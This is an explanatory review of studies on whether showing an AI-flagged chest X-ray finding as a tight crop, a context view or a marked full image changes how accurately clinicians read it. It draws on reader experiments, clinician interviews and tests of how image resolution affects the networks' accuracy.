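# Crop, surrounding context or full image: how the display of an AI-flagged finding on a chest X-ray changes clinicians' assessment

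## The three views and how their effects are measured

Some hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) software to flag possible disease on chest X-rays. The software's designers can show clinicians an enlarged crop of the flagged region, a crop that includes some of the surrounding anatomy, or the full X-ray with the location marked. The choice may affect how much disease clinicians find, how often they report disease that is absent, and whether they notice when the software has flagged the wrong place. No experiment appears to have measured accuracy with all three displays on the same AI-flagged findings. The evidence comes from studies that each test part of the question, and some are much older than current software.

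### What a chest X-ray shows

For the usual frontal view, the patient stands facing a flat detector while X-rays pass through the chest from behind. Bone and fluid absorb much of the radiation and appear pale, while air-filled lung lets most of it through and appears dark. The image does not record depth, so every structure along a ray's path adds its shadow to the same point. A point in the middle of the lung may therefore show a back rib, a front rib, several blood vessels and the breast, as well as whatever lies in the lung itself.

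This overlap hides disease. *Soft Tissue/Bone Decomposition of Conventional Chest Radiographs Using Nonparametric Image Priors* (2019) cites estimates that radiologists may miss about 30% of lung nodules (round spots less than 3 cm across, some of them early cancers), and that ribs or collarbones partly cover 82% to 95% of the missed ones. In *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* (2026), the signs of tuberculosis and the small lung cavities that the AI missed also typically lay partly behind the collarbones or upper ribs.

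Overlap can also make normal anatomy look abnormal. A blood vessel that runs straight towards the detector shows up as a round dot, much like a nodule. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial program on the radiographs of 1,506 patients at a German hospital. The program mistook end-on vessels and nipple shadows for nodules, and the edges of shoulder blades for fractures. Two chest specialists then reviewed every disagreement between the program and the original written report, with the program's output in front of them. They rejected 173 of its nodules, and the program's final count was three times theirs. The specialists' opinion was the reference standard, so a few of those 173 may have been real.

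The three displays differ mainly in how much they show of the surround, which is everything in the image outside the flagged region. The surround often helps readers recognise a normal structure that looks like disease. A nipple shadow tends to have a match at about the same height on the other side, and a vessel seen end-on is part of a branching tree of vessels. The surround can also contain evidence of disease. For example, pneumonia in the right middle lobe blurs the edge of the heart next to it, and radiologists use the lost edge to work out which part of the lung is affected.

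### What the software returns

The program that Hong, Hwang and colleagues tested in *Methods of Visualizing the Results* (2023) is fairly typical. It detects nodules, hazy shadowing in the lung and pneumothorax, which is air that has leaked into the space around the lung. For each finding (a visible abnormality that a reader or the AI reports), it gives a label, a confidence score from 0 to 100% and a location. It marks the location on the radiograph with an outline, a coloured heat map or both, and by default shows only findings that score at least 15%. Here, "AI mark" means any such box, outline or heat map. Hong and colleagues caution that the confidence score is a poor guide to the probability that an abnormality is there, so a score of 60% does not mean that 60 of every 100 such spots are disease.

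A finding can be cropped only if the AI states where it lies, which is called localisation, and some software does not do this. Under the US device rules in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), triage software alerts clinicians to urgent images but does not direct them to a place in the image. Detection software marks suspicious regions without recommending a diagnosis. Another class combines detection with diagnosis and gives the presence, location and characteristics of a finding. If such a product outputs a location, its maker must test how accurate the location is.

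### Tight crop, context view, full-image mark

In *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches*, Dayanandan and Lall (2025) interviewed sixteen clinicians about three views of a flagged region. A tight crop is an enlarged view of the region alone. A context view is a crop that includes some of the surrounding anatomy. A full-image mark shows the whole radiograph with the region marked on it.

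| View | Fine detail | Scale | Position in the chest | Comparison with the other lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight crop | Best | Lost, unless the display adds a ruler | Lost | Lost |
| Context view | Falls as the crop widens | Nearby ribs give a rough guide | Partly kept | Usually lost |
| Full-image mark | Limited by the screen | Kept | Kept | Kept |

A full chest X-ray loses detail when it is shrunk to fit a small screen. The detectors at Kromrey's hospital record 2,900 lines by 2,456 columns. If a browser window shows the whole image 1,000 pixels tall, a nodule that covers 70 pixels on the detector shrinks to about 24 on the screen. A tight crop restores all 70 pixels and can enlarge the nodule further, but the extra enlargement adds no information and also magnifies the image noise.

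A tight crop enlarges a finding to fill the window, so one that is 5 mm across can look the same size as one that is 25 mm across. Size affects what the clinician does next and what the finding is called, since radiologists call a spot of more than 3 cm a mass. Some diagnoses also depend on a comparison that can't be made from a crop. By the usual rule, a heart counts as enlarged when its width reaches half the inner width of the chest, but a crop of the heart alone doesn't show the width of the chest.

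The full-image mark keeps all of this, but a heat map covers the pixels that the clinician needs to inspect. At a radiology workstation, the reader can switch the mark off and zoom in, moving between the full image and a tight crop in a few seconds. The choice of view matters most where zooming is slow or impossible, as with a picture pasted into a report or a message on a phone.

### Searching, judging and checking

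A clinician who reads a radiograph with AI has to search the whole image for anything abnormal, judge whether a particular spot is disease, and check that the AI has pointed to the right spot. A display that helps with one of these tasks may hinder another.

Image-quality researchers distinguish searching for a lesion from judging it. In *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*, Lin and Gifford (2026) separate location-known tasks, where the observer decides whether a lesion is present at a given point, from location-unknown tasks, where the observer must also find it. Their computer model of a human reader handles a location-unknown task by first picking out candidate spots across the image and then examining each one. A tight crop removes the search stage because it shows the clinician a single candidate.

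How much it could help to mark a finding's location depends on why readers miss findings. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (2019) summarises early work by Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine, who recorded where radiologists looked while searching chest films for nodules. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In another 25%, the radiologist looked at or near it for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine classed as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked for longer and still got it wrong. The 600-millisecond threshold is a convention, and a long gaze does not prove that the reader considered the nodule and rejected it. Even so, roughly 70% of the errors occurred after the radiologist had looked at or near the nodule. Marking the location would directly address only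 the other 30%, and the rest depends on how well the reader can judge what is there.

Checking has had less attention, and one film shows why it needs its own name. In a British test of nodule software, *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* (2023), the program circled a patient's normal left first rib and missed a cancer in the lower part of the same lung. A clinician shown only a tight crop of that circle could have correctly dismissed the spot as rib and closed the case without the cancer ever appearing on the screen. A mark on the full image would have kept the cancer in view, though the clinician might still have missed it. The circles also marked a place without tracing the shape of the abnormality, so anyone cropping around one would have had to guess how large the crop should be.

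### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images under controlled display conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of detection software, notes that a study has the most statistical power for a given number of cases when every reader reads every case. It recommends at least four weeks between sessions if readers see the same cases more than once, so that they don't rely on memory. It also lists display features that may change how clinicians perform, including a mark's size, shape, border type and distance from the abnormality, and the number of marks.

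To score the answers, the researchers need a reference standard, the best available evidence of what is really in the patient's chest. In Hong's study a chest radiologist set it by going through each radiograph beside the same patient's CT scan, which images the body in slices and so avoids most of the overlap. Two proportions follow:

- Sensitivity is the share of radiographs with the abnormality that the reader calls abnormal.
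- Specificity is the share of radiographs without it that the reader calls normal. The rest are false alarms, also known as false positives.

Sensitivity and specificity can each be raised at the expense of the other. A reader who calls every film abnormal has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. A bright box marking an AI finding may make readers more likely to call a film abnormal without making them any better at telling disease from normal anatomy. In a study that reported only sensitivity, this would look like an improvement.

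The AUC deals with that problem. Readers rate their suspicion of each film on a scale instead of answering yes or no. The researchers then calculate sensitivity and specificity at every possible cut-off and plot sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 minus specificity). The AUC is the area under this receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It also equals the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal film gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. Say a reader gives two abnormal films 80 and 40, and three normal films 60, 30 and 10. The abnormal film has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 40 against 60), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. Since the AUC covers all cut-offs, it does not show which one a clinician would use in practice, and the FDA recommends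 reporting sensitivity and specificity beside it.

### Right answer, wrong place

All three measures can count a reader as correct by luck. In the earlier example of the film with the marked rib, a reader who believed the AI and reported a nodule at the first rib would be scored as correct, because they called the film abnormal and it was. Scoring that takes location into account would not credit this answer. In the localisation version of the ROC method (LROC), as Lin and Gifford define it, a detection counts as a true positive only if the reader also places the lesion within an acceptable distance of its true position. The free-response version (FROC) allows for several abnormalities in one patient and plots sensitivity against the number of false marks per set of images.

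Researchers must decide what counts as the right place. For scoring the software's own marks, FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) lists several rules in common use. The centre of the mark may have to fall inside the true lesion, or within some distance of the lesion's centre. Researchers may instead divide the area that the mark and lesion share by the area of the mark, or by the total area covered by the two. These rules can give different results for the same mark. For example, a box 6 cm square might have a nodule in one corner, treated here as a 2 cm square for simplicity. The box contains the whole nodule, but the centre of the box lies outside the nodule, and the shared area is only 4 of 36 square centimetres, or 11%. This mark would pass a rule that accepted any overlap but fail one that required its centre to fall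 inside the lesion.

The useful measure for a crop would be the share of the nodule inside the box, which is 100% here. Neither of the two area ratios gives this share, so a mark that scores badly on them may still make a usable crop. A mark centred well inside a large mass can pass the centre rule but make a poor crop, because it cuts off the edges of the mass.

### What a change in accuracy means on 1,000 radiographs

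Suppose 20 of 1,000 radiographs show a nodule, and a new display raises sensitivity from 70% to 80% while specificity falls from 90% to 85%.

| | Old display | New display | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules found (of 20) | 14 | 16 | +2 |
| False alarms (of 980) | 98 | 147 | +49 |

Readers find two more nodules and raise 49 more false alarms, about 25 for each extra nodule. The share of all films read correctly drops from 89.6% to 84.9%. No accuracy measure can determine whether the extra nodules are worth the extra false alarms, because that depends on how serious a missed nodule is for a patient and how serious a needless CT scan is.

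The same display has a different measured effect in a laboratory study. Researchers usually fill their test sets with abnormal films, because otherwise readers would have to go through thousands of normal ones. In a set of 500 films with nodules and 500 without, the same change leads readers to find 50 more nodules and raise 25 more false alarms, so the share of correct readings rises from 80% to 82.5%. In Hong's set, 162 of the 249 radiographs (65%) were abnormal. The FDA also points out that readers are likely to perform differently on such an enriched set than in the clinic.

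The figure of 20 in 1,000 is close to what a hospital might see. *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* gives figures that work out to about 92 cancers in some 5,700 radiographs, or 1.6%. The software found 58 of them and flagged 943 patients who had no cancer, about 16 false flags for every cancer found. The hospital's ordinary written reports contained 110 false alarms on the same radiographs. A clinician reviewing that software's output in any of the three views would spend most of the time rejecting marks.

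## Sixteen clinicians compare the three views

A doctor who checks an AI finding in a web page or chat window often has to scroll and zoom to reach the relevant anatomy. Dayanandan and Lall, at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, wanted software that would choose the view for the doctor. To learn what doctors need to see, they held semi-structured interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with sixteen clinicians. One of the seven topics was how much of the surrounding image a clinician needs. Most of the others concerned how doctors read a film, which diseases they tend to miss, and a prototype that took them through the image region by region.

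### The participants

Seven of the sixteen clinicians were general physicians and two were emergency physicians. The rest were a general surgeon, a cardiac surgeon, an anaesthetist, a psychiatrist, a family physician, an oncologist and a paediatrician. None was a radiologist. Their experience ranged from about three years to 35, and eleven worked in cities. Dayanandan and Lall recruited them from the institute's hospital or through members of their laboratory, so the group is not a random sample of Indian doctors.

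The study included no radiologists, so it is a weak guide to what a hospital reading room needs. A radiologist might recognise the same spot with less magnification, or might object more strongly to losing the surrounding context. But the participants resemble the people who might rely on a picture in a browser. P15, a general physician in a rural area, said that X-rays in small villages usually arrive without a radiologist's report. P10, a general physician in a city, said that doctors have no time to study the whole film and look at it with the patient's symptoms in mind. For doctors like these, the view the software picks could be the only close look anyone takes at the X-ray.

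### Close views for calcification, wide views for the aorta

The comparison used two findings. Aortic enlargement is a widening of the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart. Calcification is a deposit of calcium, which appears as a dense white patch and is often small. For each finding, the clinicians saw a tight crop, a context view and the full image with the finding marked.

P2, a general surgeon with 24 years' experience, found the calcification clearest in the tight crop and "too small" on the full X-ray, but was happy with the full-image mark for the aorta. P12, a paediatrician, also wanted the full view for the aorta but found calcification hard to see in it. Dayanandan and Lall then asked more generally which diseases need zooming and which need context. The answers on fractures and enlarged hearts were responses to this question.

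| Finding | View that the quoted clinicians favoured | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calcification | Tight crop | Too small on the full X-ray |
| Fracture | Zoomed in | Unclear without enlargement |
| Aortic enlargement | Full-image mark | Depends on a comparison of sizes |
| Enlarged heart | Full X-ray, or the whole chest region | Depends on a ratio |

None of the quoted clinicians chose the context view for either finding. It may have been too wide for the calcification and too narrow for the aorta. A simple policy of giving small findings small crops would not work for the aorta, because the enlarged stretch takes up little of the image but a doctor can judge its width only against other structures.

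P12 wanted to zoom in on fractures but warned that zooming can lead to "a false kind of interpretation", because "the small things can appear big" and doctors are used to judging from the overall X-ray. For example, a dark line across a rib could look like a break in a tight crop. On the full film, the doctor may see that the line continues past the edge of the bone and so probably comes from a skin fold or some other overlapping structure.

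P2 viewed enlargement more favourably. Looking at an enlarged picture of the airway in the prototype, P2 said that it could pick up small things that doctors would miss. Both views could be right, since enlargement could raise both sensitivity and the number of false alarms. The size of each effect cannot be estimated from the interviews and has to come from the experiments on image size.

P12's remarks also suggest that choosing only one view is too limiting. A doctor who wants to enlarge a possible fracture and also judge it from the whole film needs two pictures or a quick way to switch between them. The prototype had something similar, a thumbnail of the whole film that highlighted the region enlarged in the main picture.

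### Why an enlarged heart needs the whole chest

The cardiothoracic ratio is the width of the heart divided by the inner width of the chest. *Systematic review and comparison of measurement methods for determining the cardiothoracic ratio* (Belde, Kettner and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1919 paper by a physician named Danzer. Danzer drew a line down the middle of the chest, measured how far the heart reached on each side, and divided the sum of the two distances by the width of the chest between the inner edges of the ribs.

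Suppose a heart extends 4 cm to the right of the midline and 10 cm to the left, in a chest 27 cm wide:

(4 + 10) / 27 = 14 / 27 = 0.52

This ratio is above the usual threshold of 0.50, so the heart counts as enlarged. If the chest were 30 cm wide, the same heart would have a ratio of 14/30, or 0.47, which is normal. A crop fitted to the heart would look the same in both patients because it leaves out the chest width. Adding a ruler to the crop would not help, since the heart would measure 14 cm in both.

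P4, the anaesthetist, wanted the display to include the complete chest region and asked for a scale to show how severe the enlargement was. If software printed the ratio beneath a crop of the heart, the doctor would have to trust both measurements, because checking them requires seeing where each line starts and ends. The prototype avoided this problem by widening the view to the whole chest region whenever the doctor selected an enlarged heart or aorta. In the example above, the widened crop would have to be at least 27 cm wide, so it would leave out little of the radiograph.

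Doctors have good reason to check the lines. Belde and colleagues found eight ways of measuring the ratio in 38 published studies, and applied five of them to the X-rays of ten patients who had also had a CT scan. In one patient, the five methods gave ratios from 0.44 to 0.52, while CT gave 0.52, so the same heart could count as normal or enlarged depending on the method. The lowest ratio came from a method that uses a single line across the heart, with no midline, and does not specify the height at which to measure the chest. They recommend measuring the heart from the midline, and the chest at the level of the dome of the diaphragm.

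The ratio also varies with how the radiographer takes the film. The heart looks larger relative to the chest when the patient has breathed out or when the X-rays pass through the body from front to back. Rotating the patient can make it look larger or smaller. Doctors check for these problems before they interpret the film, for example by counting the visible ribs to see whether the patient took a deep enough breath. A crop of the heart removes most of the ribs. A viewer may not even be able to tell which side of the body a crop shows. P6, an emergency physician, tells left from right by the shadows of the heart and stomach instead of trusting the marker on the film, and a tight crop of an upper rib would contain neither shadow.

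Clinicians who see the full image can still make the wrong diagnosis. *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* notes that it is hard to tell a truly enlarged heart from one with fluid in the sac around it, since both widen the heart's shadow on the X-ray.

### Choosing the view by type of finding

Dayanandan and Lall conclude that software should set its initial view according to how much context each disease requires. The interviews suggest a tight crop for calcification or a fracture, and the whole chest for an enlarged heart or aorta. When a disease is defined by a measurement such as the cardiothoracic ratio, the view must at least include everything being measured, whatever clinicians prefer.

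Choosing the view by the AI's label can hide evidence that the label is wrong. If the AI mistook an end-on blood vessel for a nodule, as the program in Kromrey's study did, the display would open a tight crop and cut out the branching vessels that might have revealed the mistake. One remedy would be to use the label to choose which view opens first, but keep the full image beside it.

Some labels have no region to crop. Dayanandan and Lall took their sample X-rays from a public collection described in *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2022). Radiologists drew boxes around 22 kinds of finding on its 18,000 radiographs, which came from two Vietnamese hospitals. Six other labels, including pneumonia and tuberculosis, apply to the whole image, so a designer would need some other basis for choosing a view for them. A film can also contain findings that call for different views, such as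 a calcified spot and an enlarged heart, and no single crop would suit both.

### Inferring the context from a model's best resolution

Interviewing doctors about every disease would take a long time, so Dayanandan and Lall propose training AI models on the same X-rays at several resolutions. They would then infer how much context a disease needs from the resolution at which a model performs best.

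The idea rests on the fact that each internal feature of an image-recognition network depends on a limited part of the image, called its receptive field. The pixels near the centre of this field, called the effective receptive field, have most of the influence. An effective field 200 pixels across would span almost four-fifths of the width of a 256-pixel-wide image, but about a fifth of a 1,024-pixel-wide one. The larger image contains finer detail, but each feature draws on a smaller part of the chest.

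Ul Haque, Dubey and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of image resolution on automated classification of chest X-rays*, trained two kinds of network on 377,110 radiographs, with images from 256 to 2,048 pixels wide. The networks classified some findings better at high resolution and many others better at lower resolution. After inspecting the receptive fields, the researchers concluded that smaller images suit findings that require a large field. Dayanandan and Lall turn this into a display rule, under which the doctor should get a wide view if the model does best with small images and a close view if it does best with large ones.

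Dayanandan and Lall tried the rule on VinDr-CXR by training a separate network for each of 25 labels. For aortic enlargement, the AUC was 0.879 at 256 pixels, 0.849 at 512 and 0.801 at 1,024, which fits the clinicians' preference for a wide view. For clavicle fractures, the AUC was 0.707, 0.822 and 0.607 at the same resolutions. For calcification, 512 pixels was again the best, at 0.857, with 256 close behind at 0.848. They consider the pattern broadly consistent with what the clinicians told them.

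However, the experiment did not vary the context, because the network received the whole radiograph at every resolution. If a network recognises a disease at 256 pixels, recognition probably doesn't depend on fine detail, but it may or may not depend on the surrounding context. To test that directly, researchers would have to change the width of the crop while keeping the detail constant.

The training schedule is another problem. To save computing time, Dayanandan and Lall used early stopping with a patience of one, so a single round without improvement could end training. The 1,024-pixel networks came last on 23 of the 25 labels, including nodules and rib fractures, which should benefit most from fine detail. The networks for large images had probably not finished learning. This could also explain the falling scores for the aorta, in which case we could learn little about context from them.

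Another weakness of the clavicle result is that it may depend on only two fractures. By majority vote, the radiologists who labelled VinDr-CXR found a clavicle fracture on one of the 15,000 training images and two of the 3,000 test images. Dayanandan and Lall don't specify which images or votes they used for scoring, but if they used the official test set, each fracture accounts for half of the AUC. If the network first rated one fracture above every film without a fracture, and then above only half of those films, that change alone would lower the AUC by 0.25, more than the whole drop from 0.822 to 0.607. The aorta and calcification results are more reliable, with 220 and 194 positive test images by Nguyen and colleagues' count.

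Other studies trained networks on larger collections and found much smaller changes. The table gives AUCs for an enlarged heart, which is a large finding, and for pneumothorax, which may show only as a thin line near the edge of the lung. The first two studies used the same type of network, EfficientNet-B4. The third, *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (Wollek, Hyska and colleagues, 2023), used another common type and stopped training after ten rounds without improvement.

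| Finding | Study | 256 pixels | 512 pixels | 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Dayanandan and Lall | 0.918 | 0.911 | 0.864 |
| Enlarged heart | Ul Haque and colleagues | 0.824 | 0.823 | 0.822 |
| Enlarged heart | Wollek and colleagues | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.908 |
| Pneumothorax | Dayanandan and Lall | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.716 |
| Pneumothorax | Ul Haque and colleagues | 0.880 | 0.906 | 0.919 |
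| Pneumothorax | Wollek and colleagues | 0.858 | 0.859 | 0.877 |

The studies used different collections, so the rows are useful mainly for comparing how the AUC changes with resolution. For the enlarged heart, the AUC falls by 0.055 between 256 and 1,024 pixels in Dayanandan and Lall's experiment and by 0.002 in Ul Haque's. Dayanandan and Lall reprint Ul Haque's figures in an appendix as support for the rule, but a drop of 0.002 is within the variation between training runs. For pneumothorax, the AUC rises in one experiment and falls in the other. Dayanandan and Lall's figures would favor a wide view for pneumothorax under the rule, but they write elsewhere in the paper that magnification makes a small pneumothorax at the top of the lung easy to identify.

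The appendix also contains results from an earlier study by Carl Sabottke and Bradley Spieler that fit the proposal somewhat better. In that study, the AUC for an enlarged heart peaked at 0.927 with images 320 pixels wide and fell to 0.882 at 600. The AUC for nodules peaked at a larger size, 448 pixels, but it also fell above that size, from 0.868 to 0.833, so a large receptive field can't fully explain the losses at high resolution.

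A much larger comparison, *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2026), supports part of the idea. It used 816,183 radiographs from seven collections, including VinDr-CXR. Increasing the resolution from 224 to 512 pixels improved classification most, on average, for small findings and those that depend on a sharp boundary, and changed it little for findings in large structures. The researchers also tried 1,024 pixels on three of the collections, though not on VinDr-CXR, and saw a significant gain in only two of fifteen comparisons. Resolution experiments can therefore help identify findings that need fine detail, but they don't show that findings in large structures get worse without a wide view, or how wide a crop should be.

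Wollek's heat maps show a deeper problem with using the AUC in this way. The researchers drew boxes around the areas that most influenced each network and compared them with hand-drawn boxes, counting a match when the overlap was at least 10% of the total area the two boxes covered. For enlarged hearts, the network trained at 256 pixels matched 27 of 28 boxes and the one trained at 1,024 pixels matched 15, even though their AUCs were almost identical. Inspection showed that the high-resolution networks had highlighted the right region but only parts of the heart. A network can evidently classify an enlarged heart well while its heat map covers only a fragment of it, so a high AUC doesn't show how much of the chest a doctor needs to see to measure the ratio.

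For nodules, the number of matches rose from 0 of 18 at 256 pixels to 11 of 18 at 1,024. Software that cropped around such heat maps would therefore miss the nodules at the lower resolution and cut off parts of many hearts at the higher one.

### Preferences without a test of accuracy

Dayanandan and Lall asked clinicians which view they preferred, but did not measure whether they read X-rays more accurately with it. The sample X-rays came with their diagnoses. A tight crop may be enough for a doctor who already knows that a white patch is calcification, but a doctor who has to decide whether the patch is calcification, an early cancer or the end of a rib may want to see more. A clear picture can also make a doctor more confident in a wrong answer, which is close to what P12 feared.

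It is also hard to tell how widely the clinicians agreed. Dayanandan and Lall quote only P2, P4 and P12 on the choice of view, and don't say how many of the sixteen preferred each option. These three seem to agree, but quotations chosen to illustrate a theme can't show how many clinicians disagreed.

The interviews also did not include an AI error. The marked regions came from boxes that radiologists had drawn for VinDr-CXR. Three radiologists had independently labelled each training image, and two senior radiologists had settled the final labels for each test image. The clinicians were choosing between views of regions that experts had already located. They might have valued the full image more if some boxes had been in the wrong place, a situation tested directly in the experiments on misplaced AI marks.

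No study since the interviews appears to have tested accuracy across the three views. The pilot study *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) compared how radiologists looked at chest X-rays with and without computer marks, but did not compare crops with full images.

An experiment in *Mask of truth* (2024) came closer to varying the surrounding context. The researchers hid different regions of chest X-rays, sometimes the lungs themselves, to test whether a correct diagnosis was still possible from what remained visible. A radiology resident with five years' experience labeled the diseases in 75 images. The test had one reader and three images for each combination of disease and mask, so a single changed answer would change that combination's score by a third.

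## Circling a spot and masking the rest of the X-ray

Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel (1993), at the University of Pennsylvania, ran a larger masking experiment some thirty years before *Mask of truth*, while trying to explain why a plain circle helped radiology residents find lung tumours. *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* describes five experiments with 27 residents in all. Each tested a circle on the X-ray, which resembles a full-image mark. One also hid much of the surrounding image, making it the closest laboratory counterpart to cropping.

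### Circling the places where readers looked longest

The circles came from eye-tracking research. Readers often look straight at the tumours they miss. The Pennsylvania group found that readers spent an average of 2.44 seconds on the site of a missed tumour, almost as long as on a reported tumour (2.76 seconds) and far longer than on a normal area (0.51 seconds). A long look at a spot the reader did not report was therefore a hint of a missed tumour.

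In 1990, Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski tried showing readers that hint, using a procedure that Krupinski and Borah describe in a later article. Six residents searched 40 chest images, half of them with nodules, for 15 seconds each. They then saw each image again, with a circle around every place where they had looked for more than a second in total. In a control session, they took a second look without circles. Performance rose by 16% with the circles and did not change without them.

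Krupinski and colleagues' 1993 paper reports that, compared with the plain second look, the cue increased true positives by 20% and decreased false positives by 27%. If the cue had only made residents more willing to report something, both would have risen. Krupinski and Borah say only that false positives did not increase, so the size of the benefit for false positives is less certain than its direction.

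In a 1991 replication, the group circled places likely to contain tumours without using an eye tracker. Performance rose by 21%, so circles could help without being based on where the reader had looked. The group then compared different marks at the same places with the same readers, and only a complete circle gave a large improvement. Weaker marks, such as a dashed circle, tended to raise true positives but led to more false positives than the complete circle. The five experiments were meant to explain this difference.

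### A fifth of a second to judge one place

Krupinski and colleagues used 40 chest images, 20 of them with a single simulated tumour. They chose tumours that readers would find less than half the time, because a cue was most likely to help with those. The tumours measured 0.8 to 2.0 cm across on the screen. The circle spanned 5 degrees of the resident's field of view, which at a distance of 70 cm is about 6 cm, or a quarter of the image's width. It enclosed a good deal of normal lung as well as the tumour, so cropping the image to the circle would produce a context view rather than a tight crop.

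The researchers also circled anatomically matching positions on the tumour-free images, so the circle gave no information about whether a tumour was present. A resident who always answered "tumour" would have been right on half the images.

Before each image, the resident saw a blank grey screen with two short black lines marking the top and bottom of the region to judge. The resident looked there and pressed a button. The X-ray appeared for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to move, and then a random noise pattern replaced it. The resident then rated the region from 1 (definitely no tumour) to 5 (definitely a tumour). The circle marked the region on some images while the X-ray was visible, but on the others the resident had to remember where the region was.

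In the first experiment, five residents also searched the images freely, with no cue at all.

| Display | Viewing time | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Free search | 15 seconds | 0.502 |
| Advance cue | 0.2 seconds | 0.608 |
| Advance cue plus circle | 0.2 seconds | 0.767 |

Free search was no better than guessing, partly because the tumours chosen were so faint. With more obvious tumours, free search would have done better, so a cue could not have helped as much.

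The circle raised residents' AUC by 0.159 over the advance cue, more than the 0.106 difference between the advance cue and free search. Residents knew where to look in both the cue and circle conditions, so a mark can help even when the reader is already looking at the right place.

In the second experiment, four new residents judged the images at both 200 milliseconds and two seconds. The average AUC rose from 0.628 to 0.660 with the extra time, but the difference was not statistically significant, and four residents are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The circle helped about equally at both durations, so its advantage did not depend on the very short view.

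### Eye movements inside the circle

In the third experiment, Krupinski and colleagues tracked the eyes of another four residents, who could look at each image for up to 15 seconds and usually stopped after about five. The residents directed 15% of their fixations (the pauses between eye movements) at the tumour when it was circled, compared with 8% when it was not. The circle also kept their fixations closer together, covering 18% of the region instead of 24%.

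The average fixation was 1.75 degrees from the tumour's centre with the circle and 1.95 degrees without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Even the largest tumour had a radius of about 0.8 degrees, so most fixations fell outside the tumour in both conditions. The circle brought residents' gaze closer to the tumour both when they reported it and when they missed it, so looking closer to the tumour did not guarantee that they would recognise it.

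Krupinski (1994), in *Perceptual enhancement of pulmonary nodule recognition in chest radiographs*, gives this steadier gaze as one reason circling works, along with isolating the region and shielding it from distracting anatomy. But a steadier gaze can't explain the result of the first experiment, where the image disappeared before readers could move their eyes. At least part of the benefit must come from how readers process what they see in a single glance.

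### Hiding the surround

If the circle works by helping readers ignore the rest of the chest, removing the rest should have a similar effect. In the fourth experiment, ten residents saw each image with all, half or a quarter of the surround, and plain grey replaced the missing parts. Each version appeared for 200 milliseconds after the advance cue, both with and without the circle.

| | Full surround | Half | A quarter |
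|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours reported, no circle | 59% | 57% | 61% |
| False alarms, no circle | 43% | 38% | 29% |
| Tumours reported, circle | 72% | 70% | 70% |
| False alarms, circle | 30% | 33% | 32% |

Masking mainly stopped residents from reporting tumours that weren't there. Without the circle, cutting the surround to a quarter lowered false alarms from 43% to 29%, or from about nine to about six per resident on the 20 tumour-free images. Removing half the surround did not significantly improve the AUC, but going down to a quarter did. In the paper's discussion, the researchers also credit masking with helping residents find more tumours, but the share of tumours residents reported rose only from 59% to 61%.

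When the spot was circled, masking the rest of the X-ray made no significant difference. A circle on the complete image kept false alarms as low as heavy masking did, and residents reported about ten percentage points more tumours with the circle. Ten residents are too few to establish that the masked and unmasked versions were exactly equal, but nothing in the figures suggests that masking helps once the spot is clearly outlined. This result is the most relevant to choosing between a context view and a full-image mark, and it favours the mark, which leaves the rest of the chest available for checking.

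The masking in this experiment differed from cropping in two ways. First, the region stayed the same size on the screen, so residents gained no magnification or detail. This helps isolate the effect of the surround, but a real crop would usually enlarge the region as well. Second, even the most heavily masked image showed a lot of anatomy. If the researchers removed the outermost parts of a roughly square image about 25 cm wide, a disc about 15 cm across would have remained, which would make a generous context view. Nobody saw the region alone, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about a tight crop.

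### Tumours just outside the circle

Ignoring the area around the region can mean missing disease there. In the fifth experiment, the researchers added a second simulated tumour to half of the images, outside the region but within 2.5 degrees of its edge (about 3 cm on the screen). For each image, four residents made one decision about the region and one about the zone around it. They knew that each zone was equally likely to contain a tumour or not.

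| | No circle | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours reported inside the region | 59% | 81% |
| False alarms inside | 44% | 36% |
| Tumours reported just outside | 35% | 18% |
| False alarms just outside | 16% | 15% |

The circle roughly halved the detection of tumours just outside it, even though the residents had explicit instructions to look for them. Each zone had 20 tumours, so the four residents had 80 chances to find one in each zone. On those figures, the circle led to about 18 more detections inside it and 14 fewer outside, which offset most of the gain.

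Residents reported tumours outside the circle at the same rate whether or not they had just reported one inside it. The circle itself therefore seems to have been responsible, rather than residents stopping their search after finding one tumour.

The loss in the outside zone is less certain than the gain inside. The fall from 35% to 18% was statistically significant in a test that compared proportions across all the decisions, but that test is too lenient when the decisions come from only four people. The residents' AUCs rose significantly inside, from 0.611 to 0.807, while their drop in the outside zone, from 0.621 to 0.560, was not significant.

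The short viewing time probably made the loss worse, because residents looking at the region could see the outside tumours only in peripheral vision. Van De Luecht and Reed (2021), in *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer*, reviewed 25 eye-tracking studies and put the useful field of view on a chest X-ray at a radius of about 5 degrees, beyond which vision contributes little to finding a lesion. The outside tumours lay within that limit but beyond the region's edge, which was 2.5 degrees from its centre. A clinician with more time could look straight at them, and in the pilot study *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display*, three radiologists covered more of the lungs when boxes were on the image.

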